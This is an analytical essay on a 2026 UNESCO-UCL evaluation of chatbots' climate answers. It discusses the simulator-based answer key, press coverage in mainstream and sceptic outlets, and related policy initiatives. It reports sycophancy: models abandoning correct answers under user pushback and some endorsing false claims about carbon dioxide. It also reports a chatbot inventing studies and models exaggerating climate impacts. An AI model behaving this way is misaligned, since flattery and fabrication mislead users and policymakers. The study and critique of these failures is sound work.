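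En-ROADS gains speed by treating the world as one region. *C-ROADS Technical Reference* (Siegel, Campbell and colleagues) describes a similar trade-off in a sister simulator that deals with national emissions pledges. It says that aggregation and several simplifying assumptions allow that simulator to return results in seconds, and presents it as a complement to more detailed models. Such simplification suits a classroom or a negotiators' workshop, where people want to see roughly what matters. Using the simulator to decide which of two nearly equal numbers is larger, for hundreds of questions, is more demanding.

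Modellers usually check a simulator by comparing its output with the historical record and with other simulators. Siegel and colleagues included a chapter on initialisation, calibration and model testing in the April 2024 edition of the En-ROADS reference. Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches known data, and a simulator that starts in 1990 has more than three decades of energy use and temperatures to match. This is a good test of whether the simulator gets the broad trends right but a weak test of how policies combine, because the world has never tried a global coal tax alone, a global wind subsidy alone, and both together from the same starting point.

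Agreement between simulators can mislead in the same way. Two simulators might both calculate that measure A avoids 0.20°C of warming and measure B avoids 0.10°C. If the first calculates 0.25°C for the pair and the second calculates 0.32°C, their results match for each measure alone but differ on whether the combined effect is smaller or larger than the 0.30°C sum. Comparing their projections of total warming, or of one policy at a time, would not reveal this difference.

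#### Why single measures are safer ground

The claim that a coal tax would reduce warming is about as safe as any in climate policy. Coal emits more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than the energy sources likely to replace it, so the tax lowers emissions whether power companies turn to gas, wind or nuclear energy. Simulators' estimates of how much warming the tax would prevent can vary widely, even when they all show that it would prevent some.

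That doesn't hold for every measure. A tax on natural gas alone could push some power companies back to coal, and the net effect would depend on how many did that and how many chose something cleaner. Subsidies for burning wood are also hard to mark, because burning releases carbon at once and new trees take decades to absorb it again. An answer key for single-policy questions is therefore most reliable when the direction of the effect doesn't depend on which energy source replaces which. Questions mostly about coal taxes and wind subsidies would be easy to mark but also easy to answer.

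The answer for a pair of measures depends almost entirely on what replaces what. In an invented example, coal power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, wind power costs $65, and investors buy whichever is cheaper. A $10 tax alone raises the price of coal power to $60, which is still less than wind. A $10 subsidy alone cuts the price of wind power to $55, which is still more than untaxed coal. With both measures, wind costs $55 and coal costs $60, so investors choose wind. Neither measure replaces any coal alone, but together they do, so the answer is "more".

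Now suppose that wind costs $58 before any subsidy. Either the tax or the subsidy alone would make wind cheaper than coal, so adopting both achieves no more than adopting one, and the answer becomes "less". Changing one assumed price by $7 has reversed the answer, though no measure increases the use of coal in either case.

Real investors don't all switch at once, and a simulator that divides investment among several energy sources gives smoother results than this, but the sensitivity remains. Whether two measures overlap or reinforce each other depends on future costs, how quickly industries can build new plants, and how people respond to prices. Experts disagree about all three, and the disagreement grows towards 2100.

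Other uncertainties matter less. Scientists don't know exactly how much the planet warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide, but an error there changes all the results in roughly the same proportion. If the climate in the first worked example were 20 per cent more sensitive, the measures would avoid 0.24°C and 0.12°C of warming separately and 0.30°C together. The combined effect would still be less than the sum of 0.36°C, so the answer would stay the same. A person can therefore accept everything that En-ROADS computes about the atmosphere and still reasonably doubt its answer about a pair of policies.

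The answer key is most reliable where the gap between the separate and combined effects is large. If two measures avoid 0.3°C separately and only 0.15°C together, few plausible changes to the assumptions would reverse the result. If they avoid 0.29°C together, the answer could depend on unknown details. The accounts do not report how many questions were this close. Getting only those questions wrong would be a much less serious failure for a model than missing obvious overlaps.

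### Answering without the simulator

Even with a perfect answer key, it matters whether the models could use the En-ROADS simulator. The accounts do not mention that they could. If they couldn't, each had to predict from general knowledge what the simulator's 21,000 equations would produce. An energy economist would struggle to do that for close cases, and would normally use the simulator.

*SimulRAG* (2025) describes a test that allows for this. Its answer key also came solely from simulations, in climate, epidemiology and urban planning. The climate simulator was an emulator, a fast program trained to imitate the large climate models that scientists use for projections. It computes surface temperature from levels of carbon dioxide, methane, soot and sulphur dioxide. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers from the simulation results. The systems under test did not see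 those results, but they had access to the simulator.

That setup instead measures whether a model can choose sensible inputs, run the simulator and read the output correctly. A government adviser would care about this at least as much as about unaided prediction. A model that scores a third from memory might do far better if it could make the four runs and subtract. But its answer would then come from En-ROADS, so the doubts about the simulator's assumptions would apply to it too.

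The emulator in *SimulRAG* also covers much less than En-ROADS. It starts from emissions, so it doesn't need to model how a coal tax affects investment. Researchers could use such a tool to check the physical part of an En-ROADS answer against the most detailed climate models available. They would need to check the economic part, which determines the answers to most questions about pairs of policies, against other models of the energy system.

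## How mainstream outlets reported the findings

Most headlines about the report between 16 and 18 November 2026 were about models giving up correct answers when a user disagreed. That emphasis, and often the exact wording, came from UNESCO and UCL.

### From announcement to headline

UNESCO and UCL each published an announcement on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026), a post on a small blog, links to both, and the web addresses give the gist of their titles. UNESCO's address includes "abandon climate facts" and "first sign", and UCL's includes "giving false climate information".

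Several outlets made few changes to the original headline. Das, in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, used "AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back". BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026), by a reporter in Antalya, had almost the same words after its opening phrase, and Poosuwan's Thai headline is nearly a translation of them. Kitson, writing for the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie, kept "abandon" but changed "facts" to "science". Heath, in the British magazine Geographical, followed UCL's version instead.

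UN News ran a more balanced headline, "AI gets climate science right – until users push back". Global Issues reprinted the story the same day, and allAfrica (2026) did so the next morning, adding "Africa:" to the start of the headline. In China, Sina's *联合国报告：AI模型易迎合用户而偏离气候科学事实* (2026) carried a story from the state news agency Xinhua.

Bot Mutiny warns readers not to count overlapping coverage as separate experiments, since someone who saw the story in five places saw the same study reported five times.

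Other outlets wrote their own headlines. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) emphasized how many models gave in, as did EcoPortal's *La UNESCO revela que 8 de cada 10 modelos de IA ceden* (2026), which put the figure at eight in ten. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) used a different headline, about chatbots that "cave", for links shared on social media.

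The table compares what readers saw first: the headline, and the summary or opening paragraph. Headlines without quotation marks are translations.

| Outlet | Date | Headline | Tests mentioned at the top | Accuracy before pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN News, in Global Issues | 16 Nov | "AI gets climate science right – until users push back" | Neutral questions, pushback | "most", no figure |
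| Euronews, English | 16 Nov | "Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?"; in shared links, "Chatbots cave when users push back" | Neutral questions, pushback | About 90%, in English |
| BusinessGreen | 16 Nov | "AI models shown to abandon climate facts" | Pushback | No |
| EcoPortal | 16 Nov | Eight of every ten AI models give in to climate disinformation | Pushback | No |
| Down To Earth (Das) | 17 Nov | "AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back" | Pushback, single policies, combined policies, languages | No |
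| IBTimes UK | 17 Nov | "All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims" | Pushback, policy | No |
| TechCentral.ie (Kitson) | 17 Nov | "AI models abandon climate science when challenged" | Neutral questions, pushback | 90% |
| ThaiPublica (Poosuwan) | 17 Nov | AI models abandon climate facts as soon as users object | Neutral questions, pushback, languages | 90% |
| Sina | 17 Nov | AI models tend to please users and drift from climate science | Neutral questions, pushback | About 90% |
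| Geographical (Heath) | 18 Nov | "AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information" | Pushback | No, but 88 to 96% further down |

No mainstream outlet led with the differences between languages, which was arguably a missed story. The lower accuracy in Swahili affects anyone who asks a question in Swahili, whereas the problem measured by the pushback test, in which a chatbot abandons a right answer, affects only users who argue with it.

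The 90 per cent figure gives readers some sense of proportion, but its origin is uncertain. Euronews specified "in English", which suggests that the figure is a rounding of the five-model average of 88.6 per cent. If so, the common summary "90 per cent right, but they give in" combines results from two groups of models, and subtracting the fall in the pushback test from 90 would not show how accurate the 15 models were afterwards. Heath applied the best models' range, 88 to 96 per cent, to "AI models" in general, which makes the typical model sound more accurate than UN News did.

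### Euronews in other languages

Euronews published its English article at 14:58 Central European Time and versions in Russian, French, Spanish, German and Hungarian about two minutes later. It had probably prepared them from material journalists received in advance.

Most of these headlines were about policy. Euronews told French readers that AI was unreliable for guiding climate policy (*UNESCO et l'UCL alertent : l’IA peu fiable pour guider la politique climatique*, 2026). Its German headline was that obliging chatbots can distort climate policy (*UNESCO/UCL-Bericht warnt*, 2026). It warned Hungarian readers that entrusting climate policy to AI was risky because AI flatters its users (*UNESCO–UCL jelentés*, 2026), and its Russian edition had much the same message.

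The German, Hungarian and Russian headlines combine two results that are separate, because the low policy scores apparently came from answers that nobody had disputed. A reader of the German headline might conclude that a less obliging chatbot would give sound policy advice, but none of the results support that conclusion.

The worry in these headlines is still reasonable. An official who insists to a chatbot that carbon dioxide has little effect on the climate may get it to agree, and may then ask it what to do about emissions. The chatbot's flattery would distort policy. This is a possible consequence of the pushback result, but the press accounts do not describe any test of it.

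Euronews' Spanish editors seem to have changed the headline of *La UNESCO alerta de que la IA cede ante el usuario* (2026). The web address is worded to mean that AI should not guide climate policy, but the headline is that AI gives in to users and endorses climate hoaxes if they contradict it. Euronews updated the page at 16:23, more than an hour after publishing it. The headline is closer to what the pushback test measured, but "hoaxes" is a strong word for errors that a user may sincerely believe. The summary also leaves out the 90 per cent figure that the English, French and German summaries include.

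### Eight in ten of what?

Mainstream outlets distorted the "eight in ten" figure more than any other. It is the share of abandoned answers that models gave up at the first disagreement. The fall in accuracy of 31 to 35 percentage points shows how many answers they abandoned.

The next table shows what seven accounts reported about the pushback test and whom they quoted or paraphrased. A dash means the passage on the test has no such statement.

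| Account | Fall in accuracy | Eight in ten of what | "Every model" | People quoted or paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN News, in Global Issues | – | Answers that changed | Every model gave way, and some endorsed false claims | Verdadero |
| Das | 31 to 35 points | Concessions | – | – |
| InternetUA | 31 to 35 points | Cases of agreeing with a wrong view | Every model gave up the right answer and supported false views | Ivana Drobnjak, UCL |
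| Heath | 31 to 35 points | – | Every model gave up and confirmed false statements | Verdadero |
| Kitson | – | Models | – | Verdadero, Perez-Ortiz |
| Poosuwan | – | "Cases" | – | Verdadero, Perez-Ortiz |
| Sina | – | Tests | – | Perez-Ortiz |

The accounts that gave the fall in accuracy either used "eight in ten" correctly or left it out. Of the four that omitted the fall, only UN News kept the right denominator. Omitting the fall probably made the error harder to notice. Sina reported that models abandoned scientific facts at slight disagreement in 80 per cent of tests. A writer who also gave the fall of 31 to 35 points might have noticed that the two figures could not both be true.

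Kitson, Poosuwan and Sina also have other details in common, including the 90 per cent figure and an average of 75 per cent for judging evidence, so they probably worked from the same announcement. The denominator may already have become vague in that announcement.

Verdadero also described the finding loosely in an interview for a UN podcast. Her phrase "eight out of 10 of these cases, when a user pushes back" matches the report's figure if "these cases" means the answers that eventually changed. A listener who took it to mean all challenges would think the rate was about three times as high as reported. UN News printed the correct wording just above her remark but left out the fall in accuracy, so "eight in ten" was the only number its readers had for the pushback result.

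EcoPortal's headline misreported the figure as a share of models, as Kitson did. The mistake is hard to spot because eight in ten would be exactly 12 of the 15 models, a plausible result. The headline also conflicted with the one in IBTimes UK, which reported that all 15 models agreed with false claims.

Coverage differed more subtly on how many models endorsed false claims. UN News reported that all 15 gave way, but that only "some" could be pushed into endorsing false claims, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath wrote that every model confirmed false statements, and listed that claim among them. A model that retreats to "scientists are still debating this" has given way without endorsing the opposite, which is a less serious failure. According to Bot Mutiny, UCL's announcement said that every model eventually adopted the user's incorrect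 biases, which gives Heath's stronger wording some basis but does not establish that all 15 denied the role of carbon dioxide.

Heath's statement that every model "gave up on providing correct answers" could also suggest that the models changed all their answers, although the same article reports the much smaller fall in accuracy. Bot Mutiny was unusually careful, telling readers that the result did not mean every model had changed every answer and that findings from the other tests needed "their own denominators and methods".

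### How the policy result shrank to one number

News coverage reduced the results on policy questions to a single figure, 33.8 per cent. IBTimes UK wrote that models had abandoned accurate answers after pushback, "while policy analysis accuracy fell to 33.8%". The word "fell" could give the impression that pushback also caused the low score. "Policy analysis" is too broad, because the figure covers only questions about two policy measures together.

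Kitson explained that the models did poorly when they had to judge how policies worked together, but then gave 33.8 per cent as the result of "656 climate policy questions". Those 656 included easier questions about a single measure. If, hypothetically, half were easier questions and the models averaged 75 per cent on them, the score across all 656 would be about 54 per cent. That would still be poor for a policy adviser, but well above guessing.

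UN News described the two-measure task correctly but left out the single-measure result. Das and InternetUA reported both results, so their readers could learn that models did well on the likely effect of a coal tax but badly on its combined effect with another measure. This is more useful to know than that AI is bad at policy.

Someone who reads that chatbots "abandon climate facts" and score 33.8 per cent on policy may suppose that the researchers judged both against the same standard. The pushback example about carbon dioxide concerns a settled finding, whereas the policy score measures agreement with a simulator's projections. This distinction matters for the wider dispute, but it would be hard to fit into a headline, and none of those in the table includes it. UN News and Sina had room to explain it in their articles but gave the score without mentioning the simulator. Kitson and InternetUA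 both named the simulator, En-ROADS.

### No companies and no outside experts

The coverage found so far includes no reply from an AI company. UN News, Sina and InternetUA quote or paraphrase only people who worked on the report, and they do not mention asking a company or an independent climate modeller for comment. Kitson, Heath and Poosuwan also quote only the report's authors. A company may have responded elsewhere.

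Reporters may have included no company replies because they did not know which companies to contact. UN News and InternetUA do not name the 15 models. But a company could have told readers whether the versions tested were still in use and whether it had changed its training since.

An independent modeller would have been easier to find, particularly at a climate conference. The obvious question was whether other simulators agree with En-ROADS on which pairs of policies overlap. Without a modeller's answer, reporters could repeat that the AI models did no better than chance but could not tell readers how reliable the answer key was.

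### Are "cave" and "abandon climate facts" fair?

Both phrases are reasonable. To cave is to yield under pressure, and all 15 models did so on some questions, mostly at the first objection. The models dropped roughly a third of their right answers during the test, which is a serious failure in a product people use to look things up.

The harsh language in the coverage came from UNESCO. Verdadero, the report's lead author there, told UN News that AI "could just abandon a scientific fact", and Heath quotes her as saying that the models could "so easily abandon truth". UNESCO's announcement also had "abandon" in its title.

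The main objection to these headlines is that they suggest models gave in more often than they did, since about two thirds of the correct answers survived. "Chatbots cave when users push back" does not strictly mean that they always do, but a reader given no figure will probably imagine something closer to always than to a third of the time. UN News fairly wrote that models "often" abandon facts, but most headlines had no such qualifier.

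"Abandon" also suggests a lasting change. After a model gives way to one user, the next person to ask the same neutral question in a new conversation will probably still get the right answer. The pushback test found unreliability within a conversation, which Heath's "easy to pressure" conveys better.

Both phrases therefore describe the kind of failure fairly but overstate how common it was. They are fairest where the outlet also reported the fall in accuracy, as Das did in the first paragraph. EcoPortal's headline is harder to defend because it gives a precise number for something the researchers did not find. The Euronews headlines that blamed flattery for bad policy advice have a similar problem, since adding "sometimes" would not make them accurate.

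## How Breitbart and climate-sceptic sites reported the findings

Breitbart ran its story on 16 November under the headline "U.N. Complains AI Chatbots Entertain Challenges to Climate Dogma". The author, John Hayward, got the main figures right and included some that UN News had left out. But he used them to support the claim that chatbots back away from climate policies when sceptics question them, which the researchers apparently did not test.

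Two climate-sceptic sites (sites that dispute mainstream climate science or the case for climate policy) followed. William Teach commented on Hayward's article the next morning in *UN Has Hissy Fit Over AI Giving Wrongthink Answers On Climate Doom* (Pirate's Cove, 2026). Worrall (2026) covered the story for Watts Up With That on 18 November in *United Nations Complains AI Models are Not Adhering to their Climate Brainwashing*.

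### Hayward's article

Hayward opened by saying UNESCO had complained that chatbots are too willing to "abandon climate change dogma" when they talk to sceptics. According to him, the report gave chatbots generally high marks on climate facts but claimed that they too readily back away from "the climate movement's policy preferences" under repeated questioning.

Hayward then quoted the report's policy results, up to 94.5 per cent for single measures and 33.8 per cent for pairs, and the researchers' conclusion that AI "cannot replace validated simulation models or expert analysis". Next he covered the pushback test of 15 models and its "mean drop of 31 to 35 points". He also explained sycophancy fairly.

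Hayward's numbers were more complete than those in several mainstream accounts, including UN News. The word "mean" in his quotation supports the reading that 31 and 35 are averages across models, though he blurred this slightly by writing that all the models "suffered" the mean drop.

Unlike UN News, he also reported that larger models and current flagship models generally did better than smaller or older ones, but that the best tended to judge evidence as poorly as the rest. Someone who pays for a more powerful chatbot may therefore get more reliable facts but not better assessments of new studies.

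Hayward's verbs set much of the article's tone. The article says the report "lamented" the low score on combined policies and its authors "huffed" that AI can't replace expert analysis. Many of Breitbart's readers would probably agree with that last remark, which warns against letting chatbots design climate policy.

### Two tests become one

The figures in the article come from tests that worked differently:

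| Figure | What the models had to do | Did anyone dispute their answers? |
|---|---|---|
| 94.5% | Predict the effect of one climate measure (best result) | Apparently not |
| 33.8% | Compare two measures together with the sum of their separate effects (average) | Apparently not |
| Fall of 31 to 35 points | Keep to answers they had got right | Yes |

Hayward's claim about "policy preferences" combines the policy from the first two rows with the sceptical user from the third. The passage he quoted in support does not mention users. Das listed separately how well models represented climate science, whether they could reason about policy, and whether they kept to correct answers when challenged.

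None of the press accounts mentions an experiment that tested what Hayward described. To test it, researchers would have to ask a chatbot whether a government should adopt a carbon tax, object if it said yes, and see whether it withdrew the recommendation.

The models' average score of 33.8 per cent on pairs of policies isn't evidence that they are lukewarm about climate policy, because it doesn't show whether they were more often too pessimistic or too optimistic. A model loses the mark for being too optimistic if it answers "more" when two policies overlap, and for being too pessimistic if it answers "less" when they reinforce each other.

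Euronews' German headline and IBTimes UK merged the two tests in much the same way as Hayward. The mistake is easy to make without a political motive, especially since, in the passage Hayward quoted, accuracy on combined policies "collapses".

The error did more damage in Breitbart's version. Euronews readers would learn the wrong cause of a real weakness, but Breitbart readers would believe that a UN agency wants chatbots to defend the climate movement's policies against doubters. "Dogma" would have been a reasonable word if the researchers had marked models down for not defending those policies, but they did not.

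### Hayward's three objections

Hayward also questioned whether the experts deserve so much trust, since they may oversell the benefits of their policies, misjudge whether those benefits outweigh the costs, or mispredict how policies interact. These are sensible worries about anyone who advises a government, but some affect the report's results much more than others.

The worry about interactions is the most relevant because En-ROADS may be wrong about close cases, so a model that gave a different answer might be correct. This also weakens the advice Hayward quoted, since the researchers recommend simulators and expert analysis for questions that simulators can get wrong.

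Even if the En-ROADS simulator, which supplied the answer key, was only moderately reliable, the AI models were bad at the task. Suppose En-ROADS and a language model were each right about 80 per cent of pairs, and their mistakes were unrelated. They would both be right on 64 per cent of pairs and make the same mistake on about another 2 per cent, so they would agree about two thirds of the time. The models agreed with En-ROADS only about a third of the time.

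Overselling matters less. A coal tax might also clean the air and raise revenue, but only its effect on warming counts in the answer key. If experts expected the tax to avoid 0.20°C of warming and it avoided 0.05°C, they would have oversold it fourfold, but "reduces warming" would still be the right answer. When a question compares two policies, exaggerating both effects by the same factor wouldn't change the answer either.

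The answer could change if the simulator exaggerates some effects more than others. Suppose it showed a coal tax avoiding 0.20°C, a wind subsidy 0.10°C and the two together 0.25°C. The answer would be "less", because the separate effects add up to 0.30°C. If the tax alone would really avoid only 0.12°C, the separate effects would add up to 0.22°C, and the right answer would be "more".

The objection about costs does not apply, because the questions were about temperature. A chatbot could match the answer key on every question and still tell a user that a coal tax costs too much.

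Hayward moved the discussion to policy, where his three objections have some merit. None of them addresses the report's clearest example of failure, in which some models endorsed a false claim about carbon dioxide under pressure. Mistakes by experts about carbon taxes would not change the fact that carbon dioxide warms the planet.

### Pirate's Cove

Teach's post is mostly passages from Hayward's article, with a few remarks in between. Nothing in it suggests that Teach had read the report. Its only link to the UNESCO document is in the text copied from Breitbart.

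Teach opens with "How dare anything give a non-approved answer based on science!" Hayward described chatbots as abandoning a position. Teach goes further by describing the answers they moved to as scientific. But the pushback in the test gave the models no scientific basis for dropping a correct answer.

In a more interesting remark, Teach supposes for the sake of argument that humans have caused most or all of the current warming, then asks why most climate policies involve higher taxes and less freedom. This is a coherent objection to climate policy, and it separates the science from the policy, which Hayward had conflated. A chatbot that kept affirming the finding about carbon dioxide could still help Teach argue against the taxes.

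Teach also quotes a UNESCO recommendation that AI systems used for important climate information should undergo "independent evaluation, monitoring and accountability", and comments, "By independent they mean their own cult officers." Teach gives no evidence about whom UNESCO has in mind, though it is fair to ask who would do the evaluating, since people who distrust the UN may not see an evaluator chosen by a UN agency as independent. The recommendation also covers how well AI systems communicate uncertainty, which climate sceptics often accuse them of doing badly.

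### Watts Up With That

Watts Up With That calls itself the world's most viewed site on global warming and climate change. Worrall's headline on the site keeps Breitbart's verb, "complains", but replaces "dogma" with "brainwashing". This is a harsher charge because it means somebody planted the belief on purpose, whereas people may hold a dogma sincerely.

The summary under Worrall's headline quotes UNESCO's Verdadero complaining about how easily the models could "abandon truth". The headline calls this brainwashing.

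The quotation also suggests where Worrall found it. In it, the models become more agreeable to a user's "[misinformation]", and the square brackets show that an editor inserted or replaced the word. Heath printed the same sentence with the same brackets in an article that went online about 15 hours before Worrall's. Worrall probably took it from Heath, or else both took it from an announcement by UNESCO or UCL. Worrall may also have read the report, but the shared brackets suggest that the quotation came from press material instead.

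The article's picture shows HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It is an odd choice because HAL is famous for refusing an astronaut's order, while the models in the pushback test tended more towards giving in too easily.

Searches by topic found no other conservative outlet that covered the report, and none that defended it. Such searches can easily miss articles, so this is weak evidence about conservative media as a whole. The sceptical response described here comes from three writers, one of whom mostly quoted another.

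### The best case for "dogma"

AI models tend to repeat whatever most of their training text contains. Haugen (2024), writing on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, argues that AI trained this way delivers consensus, which can be wrong. Haugen adds that AI tools default to sources such as NASA, the UN and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. On this view, an AI that promotes only one perspective stifles dissent and strengthens those already in power.

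Nalven (2026), in *AI models and their "knowledge" of climate change*, makes a more specific complaint on the same website. When asked about climate change, ChatGPT replied that virtually all climate scientists agree that human activities play a significant role. Nalven objects that this treats agreement among scientists as if it were the evidence. He also says that ChatGPT mixes policy positions with settled facts and fails to separate firm observations, such as rising carbon dioxide levels, from less certain results.

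The first complaint is partly fair. ChatGPT did mention "extensive research and data analysis", but a reader would learn more from the evidence itself than from being told how many scientists accept it. The conclusion Nalven quotes gives less support to the second complaint, because it is about human influence on the climate and contains no policy recommendation.

Journalists can also be too quick to label an argument as denial. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports that Grok, when asked whether climate change endangers the planet, noted that some people question the urgency and that wealthier nations can reduce the damage with measures such as the Dutch sea walls. That is a poor answer, because being able to build sea walls doesn't make rising seas harmless. But how much a rich country can adapt is a legitimate policy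 question, and a sceptic could reasonably resent seeing it called denial.

UNESCO co-chairs the initiative behind the report, the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, with the UN and Brazil. *Climate change*, an opinion article in the Dhaka Tribune, accuses the UN of using that initiative to "suppress open debate". The answer key for the factual questions seems likely to draw on IPCC assessments, although this does not appear in the press accounts. If it does, UNESCO was marking chatbots on their agreement with another UN body.

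Together, these points make a serious argument. The argument is that chatbots recite an official view, that the institutions behind that view also judge the chatbots, and that those institutions treat it as a fault when an ordinary user talks a chatbot out of the view. Institutions do sometimes defend mistakes when outsiders are right.

### Why giving way isn't openness

The argument fails because Haugen's premise, that models repeat text without examining the evidence, is a reason to distrust both of the chatbot's answers. The chatbot gave its second answer after someone merely disagreed with the first, so the second is no better founded.

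Breitbart's headline depends on the word "entertain" as much as on "dogma". Entertaining a challenge means considering it, even if one then rejects it. A chatbot open to debate might ask why the user doubts that carbon dioxide is the main driver of warming, explain what evidence would change its answer, and respond to the user's reply. Euronews's verb, "cave", is more accurate, because when the chatbots abandoned their answers, they mostly did so before the user had offered anything to consider.

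Nalven's own experiment is closer to a real debate. He gave alternative sources to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.0 and a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-5.2, and all three shifted to what he calls climate realism. The models may have responded to the content of the sources, which would be reasonable if the sources were good, or they may have gone along with the person who supplied them. He could test this by giving the same models equally one-sided material that exaggerates the dangers. If they shifted just as far in that direction, the first shift would be weak evidence for climate realism.

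Nalven also points out that the models forget everything when the conversation ends. Haugen wants AI to stop shutting out dissenting views, but a chatbot that agrees with each user doesn't bring those views to anyone who doesn't already hold them.

Climate sceptics can also lose out when chatbots are sycophantic, because some of their points are correct. For example, they often mention that extra carbon dioxide helps many plants to grow. If a chatbot says this and an environmentalist replies that it is a myth spread by the oil industry, a sycophantic model is liable to apologise and withdraw the claim without any evidence against it, leaving the environmentalist with a false belief.

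Models also make mistakes that a sceptic would be right to correct, such as exaggerating the impacts of climate change. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) reports a study that used statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models frequently overestimated those impacts compared with the expert consensus, and did so even more when asked to answer as a climate scientist.

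This counts against the idea that chatbots simply recite the IPCC's position, and it means that some challenges from sceptics ought to succeed. But a correction is useful only if it lasts. If a model drops an exaggeration because a sceptic complained, without weighing the reasons, it may well repeat the exaggeration when a worried user insists that things are worse than the model says.

The weakness also appears outside climate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, published in *Nature*. They retrained five AI models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. The warm versions made significantly more factual errors and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. The result would be hard to describe as a loss of climate dogma, since the researchers changed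 the models' manner rather than their politics.

An agreeable chatbot may serve sceptics worst of all. The Nerve reports that when a user seemed hostile to science, Grok called people who attend UN climate conferences "globalist parasites" and made up entire studies. A sceptic who cited one of those studies in public would be easy to discredit, and would have been better off with a chatbot that disagreed.

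Hayward could have made a fairer criticism. The example UN News and Heath give of a false claim endorsed under pressure is a denial of mainstream science. If the researchers pushed models only in that direction, their results don't show whether the same models would resist a user who insisted that warming was twice as fast as measurements indicate. Testing both kinds of false claim would show whether chatbots yield more readily to one side, which sceptics and UNESCO should both want to know.

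## What governments want AI systems to say about climate

When UNESCO presented the report, the United States was about six weeks from leaving the agency. The State Department had announced the departure on 22 July 2025, complaining that UNESCO promoted divisive social and cultural causes. On 23 July, the White House told officials to delete references to climate change from the federal government's guidance on AI risks. UNESCO was helping to run an international campaign against false information about climate change, and the chatbot report was part of it. Readers who followed these disputes could easily see the report as a contribution to them, whatever the researchers intended.

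### The Global Initiative and its declaration

The campaign is the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, which Brazil, the UN and UNESCO lead. The COP30 website describes "information integrity" as everyone being able to get reliable, evidence-based information and use it to make decisions.

Accounts differ on when the Initiative began. The United Nations' web page *Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change* gives November 2024, when G20 leaders met in Rio de Janeiro. UN Geneva's *‘A wave of truth’*, a UN News report from COP30, gives June, apparently of 2025. The earlier date is better supported, since a UN climate spokesperson welcomed the launch in remarks that described COP30, held in 2025, as "next year". The June date may refer to a later step.

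So far the Initiative has mostly paid for research and journalism. Brazil put the first $1 million into a fund that UNESCO administers, and the fund attracted 447 proposals from nearly 100 countries. By June 2026 it was financing ten projects, and the Initiative had 15 member countries. Germany promised another €2 million at COP31, but the total is still small for a worldwide programme.

The main political document of the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change is its *Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change*, which dates from COP30 in Belém, Brazil. The declaration is dated 12 November 2025 and lists 13 signatories: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Uruguay. UN News counted 12 at the time, while EnviroNews Nigeria later reported 17 founding signatories, so some countries probably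 joined during the conference. By 13 November 2026, 29 countries and the European Union had signed, according to *COP31* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

The signatories promise to promote accurate climate information and to support journalists and researchers. They also call on governments to create "policies and legal frameworks" for information integrity, and to ask technology companies whether the design of their platforms makes climate information worse. They repeatedly say all this must respect freedom of expression. The declaration does not mention AI, define disinformation or list any claims that governments should suppress.

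One of its commitments is to "reinforce trust in climate science and science-based policies". The phrase combines trust in the science with trust in the policies, though someone can trust the science completely and still oppose a policy based on it. The UN's page on the Initiative is similarly ambiguous, since it describes the aim as boosting support for urgent climate action. Accurate information may well increase that support, but an organisation that wants the support has more reason to watch for errors that reduce it than for errors that increase it.

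At COP31 on 13 November, three days before UNESCO presented the chatbot report, the Initiative issued its Priorities for Action on AI and Climate Information Integrity. The Initiative asks AI companies to assess how their systems affect climate information, publish their findings, and disclose their use of energy, water and land. It asks governments to include information integrity in their AI strategies and climate plans. Charlotte Scaddan, a UN adviser, says in Global Issues' *COP31* (2026) that the question is whether people can rely on what they are told "by AI and about it".

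The chatbot report was the kind of assessment the Initiative wanted companies to make. This gave the researchers a ready audience, but it also gave sceptical readers a reason to ask whether UNESCO would have given as much publicity to a finding that chatbots exaggerate climate dangers.

### The Antalya AI pledge

COP31 produced a separate agreement on AI that has little to do with what chatbots say. The Turkish presidency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November, the same day as the chatbot report. BusinessGreen tagged its story about the report with the pledge's name, which could lead readers to think the two were connected.

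The pledge is mainly about AI's effect on the environment. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* cites a 50 per cent rise in the electricity use of AI-focused data centres in 2025. Its signatories, which can be governments, companies, cities or charities, commit to four kinds of action:

- powering AI with more low-emission energy and building more efficient data centres
- designing, buying and disposing of AI equipment responsibly
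- supporting the measurement and reporting of AI's environmental effects
- helping developing countries to pay for and use AI for climate purposes.

None of these four commitments concerns the accuracy of climate answers. The closest link to the chatbot report is a footnote citing an earlier UNESCO-UCL publication, from 2024, on reducing the resources that generative AI uses.

ITU (2026) announced that signatories "commit to measurable actions" and that yearly tracking until 2030 would ensure accountability. The text is much weaker. It describes its objectives as "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and says they create no new obligations. Governments can tick further commitments in an annex, such as progressively requiring data centres to run on low-emission power, but ticking a box only indicates "interest and priorities".

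The pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments on its launch day, according to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026). It still lacked accountability, according to the headline of a statement by World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026).

### What the US government has ordered

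The US government's main statement on the subject is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July. It says that AI bought by the federal government should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". It also promises to reject "radical climate dogma", but that passage is about building power supplies for AI, not about chatbots' answers. The administration had therefore already used Breitbart's phrase "climate dogma".

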